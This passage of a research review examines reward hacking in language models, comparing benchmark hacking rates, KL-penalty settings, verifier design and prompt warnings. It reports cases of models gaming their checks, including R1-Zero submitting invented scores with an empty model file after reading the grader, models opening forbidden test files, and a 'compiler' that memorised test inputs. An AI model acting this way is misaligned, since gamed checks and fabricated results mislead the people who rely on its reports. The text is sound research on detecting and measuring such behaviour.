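| Kimi K2.5 | not established | same | 20.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | not established | *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | 19.0% |
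| GLM-5.1 | not established | same | 25.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | not established | same | 22.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | not established | same | 13.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | not established | same | 9.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | not established | *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, no warning | 44.9% |

The table has only one known coefficient and no model known to have trained without a penalty, so we can't use it to estimate the effect of the KL setting. Settings from a developer's earlier models may not apply to its later ones. GLM-4.5's developers dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, but they may have changed their recipe before GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also hard to classify because its final training copied specialist models, and any tendency to hack rewards could have come from them.

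Overall hacking rates can also mislead. Kimi K2.5 appears to hack relatively little in the results of Prasad and colleagues, but it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. It hacked in 46.8 per cent of the other 79.

### R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3

The two DeepSeek models in the first rows share an architecture and pretraining data, so they are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In one task, an agent had to prepare data, train a model and report how well it performed. R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, inferred that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented scores with an empty model file.

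Thaman describes the comparison as observational, because the models differ in all of their training after pretraining. V3 learned largely from example answers, while R1-Zero had only reinforcement learning. R1-Zero therefore had more opportunity to learn hacks and missed any good habits the examples taught.

V3's hacking rates for the four families of tasks can't be simple proportions. They range from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, but with the sample sizes described, a single hack in any family would produce a rate above 1 per cent. The overall gap between V3 and R1-Zero is still large, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.1 to 2.6 per cent for V3 and 10.0 to 18.5 per cent for R1-Zero.

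R1-Zero shows that a model can hack often after training with a weak KL penalty and resets of the reference model. This is unsurprising because such a penalty subtracts very little from the reward. Suppose the reference model had hacked at V3's rate of 0.6 per cent. By the formula for rare behaviour, raising that rate to 13.9 per cent requires a divergence of only 0.31 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty would be about 0.0003 standard deviations of reward. R1-Zero is therefore weak evidence about what a strong penalty towards a fixed reference model would have done.

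### One model, many hacking rates

A model's weights, and so its KL history, stay the same from one test to the next. Its hacking rate doesn't.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing coding problems to contradict the written instructions. A program can pass these tests only by violating the instructions, so every pass counts as cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses programming-contest problems that mostly have honest solutions, and lets agents see and edit the tests. In nine ambiguous problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contained mistakes.

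| Model | Test | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | *ImpossibleBench*, real software repositories, one altered test | 76% |
| Same | same, contest problems, one altered test | 2.9% |
| Same | *EvilGenie*, 145 clear problems | 0.7% |
| Same | same, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | *BAITBENCH* | 69.4% |
| Same | *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *BAITBENCH* | 62.2% |
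| Same | *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, no warning | 47.7% |
| Same | *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | 20.2% |

The models' ranking by hacking rate also changes with the benchmark. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four models on their own benchmark and on the two older ones, *ImpossibleBench* and *EvilGenie*. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on the new benchmark and least often on *ImpossibleBench*, where every model hacked at least 78 per cent of the time. On *EvilGenie*, no model exceeded 2 per cent. A study relating hacking to KL settings could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the benchmark it used.

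The prompt can affect cheating as much as the task does. Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating on one set of contest problems from 92 to 1 per cent by changing the instructions. The strictest instructions were to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. On the repository tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to hand the problem to a human reduced its cheating from 54 to 9 per cent.

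Warnings work less reliably on other tests. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the forbidden files in 34.5 per cent of tasks. That share fell to 15.9 per cent after a vague warning about hacking, and to zero after an instruction not to open solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more often with the vague warning than without it. In *BAITBENCH*, a rule against invalid shortcuts lowered the average rate by only 6 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8 points.

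The benchmarks also disagree about what counts as a hack. When Claude Opus 5 found the tests in the planted folder, it used them, told the user it had, and offered to start again without them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* counts this as a hack, just as it would if the model had hidden what it did.

### Changes between generations

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, show much less hacking in Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in Claude Sonnet 4. Gabor and colleagues cite results on coding tasks that Anthropic chose because they tend to elicit hacking. Sonnet 4 failed the hidden tests 5 per cent of the time, and an automated classifier flagged 14 per cent of its attempts as hacking. Both figures were 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.5.

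The fall also appeared in an outside test, *EvilGenie*, where GPT-5 as judge classed 4.5 per cent of Sonnet 4's attempts as hacks and none of Sonnet 4.5's. Including heuristic solutions, such as solving small inputs properly and returning zero for all large ones, raises Sonnet 4's figure to 25.3 per cent. It is unclear whether Anthropic's classifier counts these.

Without Anthropic's KL settings, nobody outside the company can tell whether the penalty contributed to this fall. Repaired training environments, changed rewards, better example answers or some combination of these could have produced it.

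A low rate on one test also does not mean that hacking has gone away. Gabor and colleagues warn that better models may stop needing to hack on a fixed benchmark and do it on harder tasks instead. Thaman's results are consistent with this. All 13 models hacked more on harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same opportunities to cheat but took about twice as many steps to solve honestly. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from zero to 1.8 per cent, though that rise is too small to be reliable by itself. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, hacked in more than two-thirds of the *BAITBENCH* runs.

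Thaman found that reward hacking in OpenAI's models rose from 0.9 per cent for GPT-4o to 6.8 per cent for o1 and 11.8 per cent for o3. METR found hacks in 18 of 789 attempts (2.3 per cent) by the newer GPT-5, on a different set of tasks. The two tests aren't comparable, so the lower figure doesn't show that OpenAI reversed the rise. Across developers, *EvilGenie* found no significant trend over time.

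### What else differs between models

**Verifier quality.** Thaman made the grading harder to exploit by protecting the grader's files, checking intermediate steps, varying intermediate outputs and limiting file access. This cut the tested models' average hacking rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. Thaman made these changes to a test, but similar changes to a training environment would leave fewer hacks for reinforcement learning to reward. Two developers using the same β could therefore produce models that hack at very different rates.

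An error rate doesn't fully describe a verifier either. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments, the number of prompts on which the verifier accepted the same wrong answer explained 43 per cent of the variation in how the odds of hacking changed, while its error rate explained 12 per cent.

**Amount of reinforcement learning.** The OpenAI series is consistent with the idea that more reinforcement learning leads to more hacking. Thaman found the same pattern at Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek by comparing models he classes as more focused on reasoning with models he classes as less focused on it. But he didn't base this classification on published amounts of training. He puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the group with more emphasis on reinforcement learning and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the other, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed enough for anyone to check this. More training could also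 mean more divergence, more exposure to faulty tests or more skill, and the comparison can't show which of these leads to more hacking.

Results from two benchmarks conflict on whether stronger models hack more. In *ImpossibleBench*, stronger models generally cheated more, with some exceptions among Anthropic's models. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found in *SpecBench* that stronger models hacked less when used as agents to write large programs from scratch, from JSON parsers to operating-system kernels.

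The two benchmarks can mislead in opposite directions about weak models. *SpecBench* gives the agent tests of individual features and hides tests that combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test requires both in one query. *SpecBench* measures hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one. This catches blatant cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised its test inputs, but it also gives a large gap to a weak model that honestly fails to make its features work together. On *ImpossibleBench*, a weak model may score well because it lacks the skill to cheat by satisfying contradictory tests.

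Differences in ability don't explain much of the variation in hacking rates in Thaman's results. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88.5 per cent of the tasks and never hacked, while o3 solved 87.9 per cent and hacked 11.8 per cent of the time.

Different starting models can also respond differently to the same recipe. When Khalifa and colleagues gave eight models the same reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. How often a trained model hacks can also depend on how it picks tokens at test time. One of their models hacked 96 per cent of the time when it always chose the most likely token, and 85 per cent when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

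Developers leave much more than β undisclosed. DeepSeek has published most of R1-Zero's settings but not its total divergence from the starting model. For the closed models that make up much of these benchmarks, it is not known whether training used a KL penalty at all.

### Two explanations for hacking in released models

Reward hacking doesn't seem to require dropping the KL penalty. R1-Zero was trained with one and hacked even more often than o3, and DeepSeek also reported hacking of its helpfulness reward in a programme that used a KL penalty. METR reported o3's hacks only months after several open recipes had dropped the penalty, but this timing doesn't show that developers had removed a safeguard, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o3 had one. Dropping the penalty may still have made hacking worse in some models, since no benchmark compares two released models that differ only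 in whether they were trained with the penalty.

The other explanation is that hacking became more common because developers moved reinforcement learning from maths problems to coding and agent tasks, where there is more to exploit. The benchmark results fit this explanation better. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no hacking in any agent's runs on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems. On BFCL, which tests whether models can call software functions correctly, automated checks flagged most runs, and auditors agreed with most of the flags. Models still differed on tasks that could be hacked. GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 hacks per run and Kimi K3 0.8, almost always by writing training examples to match failed test items. The GPT models averaged 0.3 and 0.1, mostly by repeating the same recipe with different random seeds until one scored well.

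These results show where trained models hack, but not where they learned to do it. R1-Zero also doesn't fit this second explanation well. Its reinforcement learning covered maths, contest programming and logic, with no tool use, and DeepSeek says that even R1 had very little reinforcement learning on software engineering. Yet R1-Zero had the highest hacking rate on Thaman's agent tasks. It could have learned a general habit of satisfying whatever checker it faced, perhaps from the test cases in its programming problems, or it could have lacked the later training that discourages such behaviour in other models. Exploitable tasks probably explain the larger part of the hacking, but we can't tell from the hacking rates of released models how much of it began in training on those tasks.
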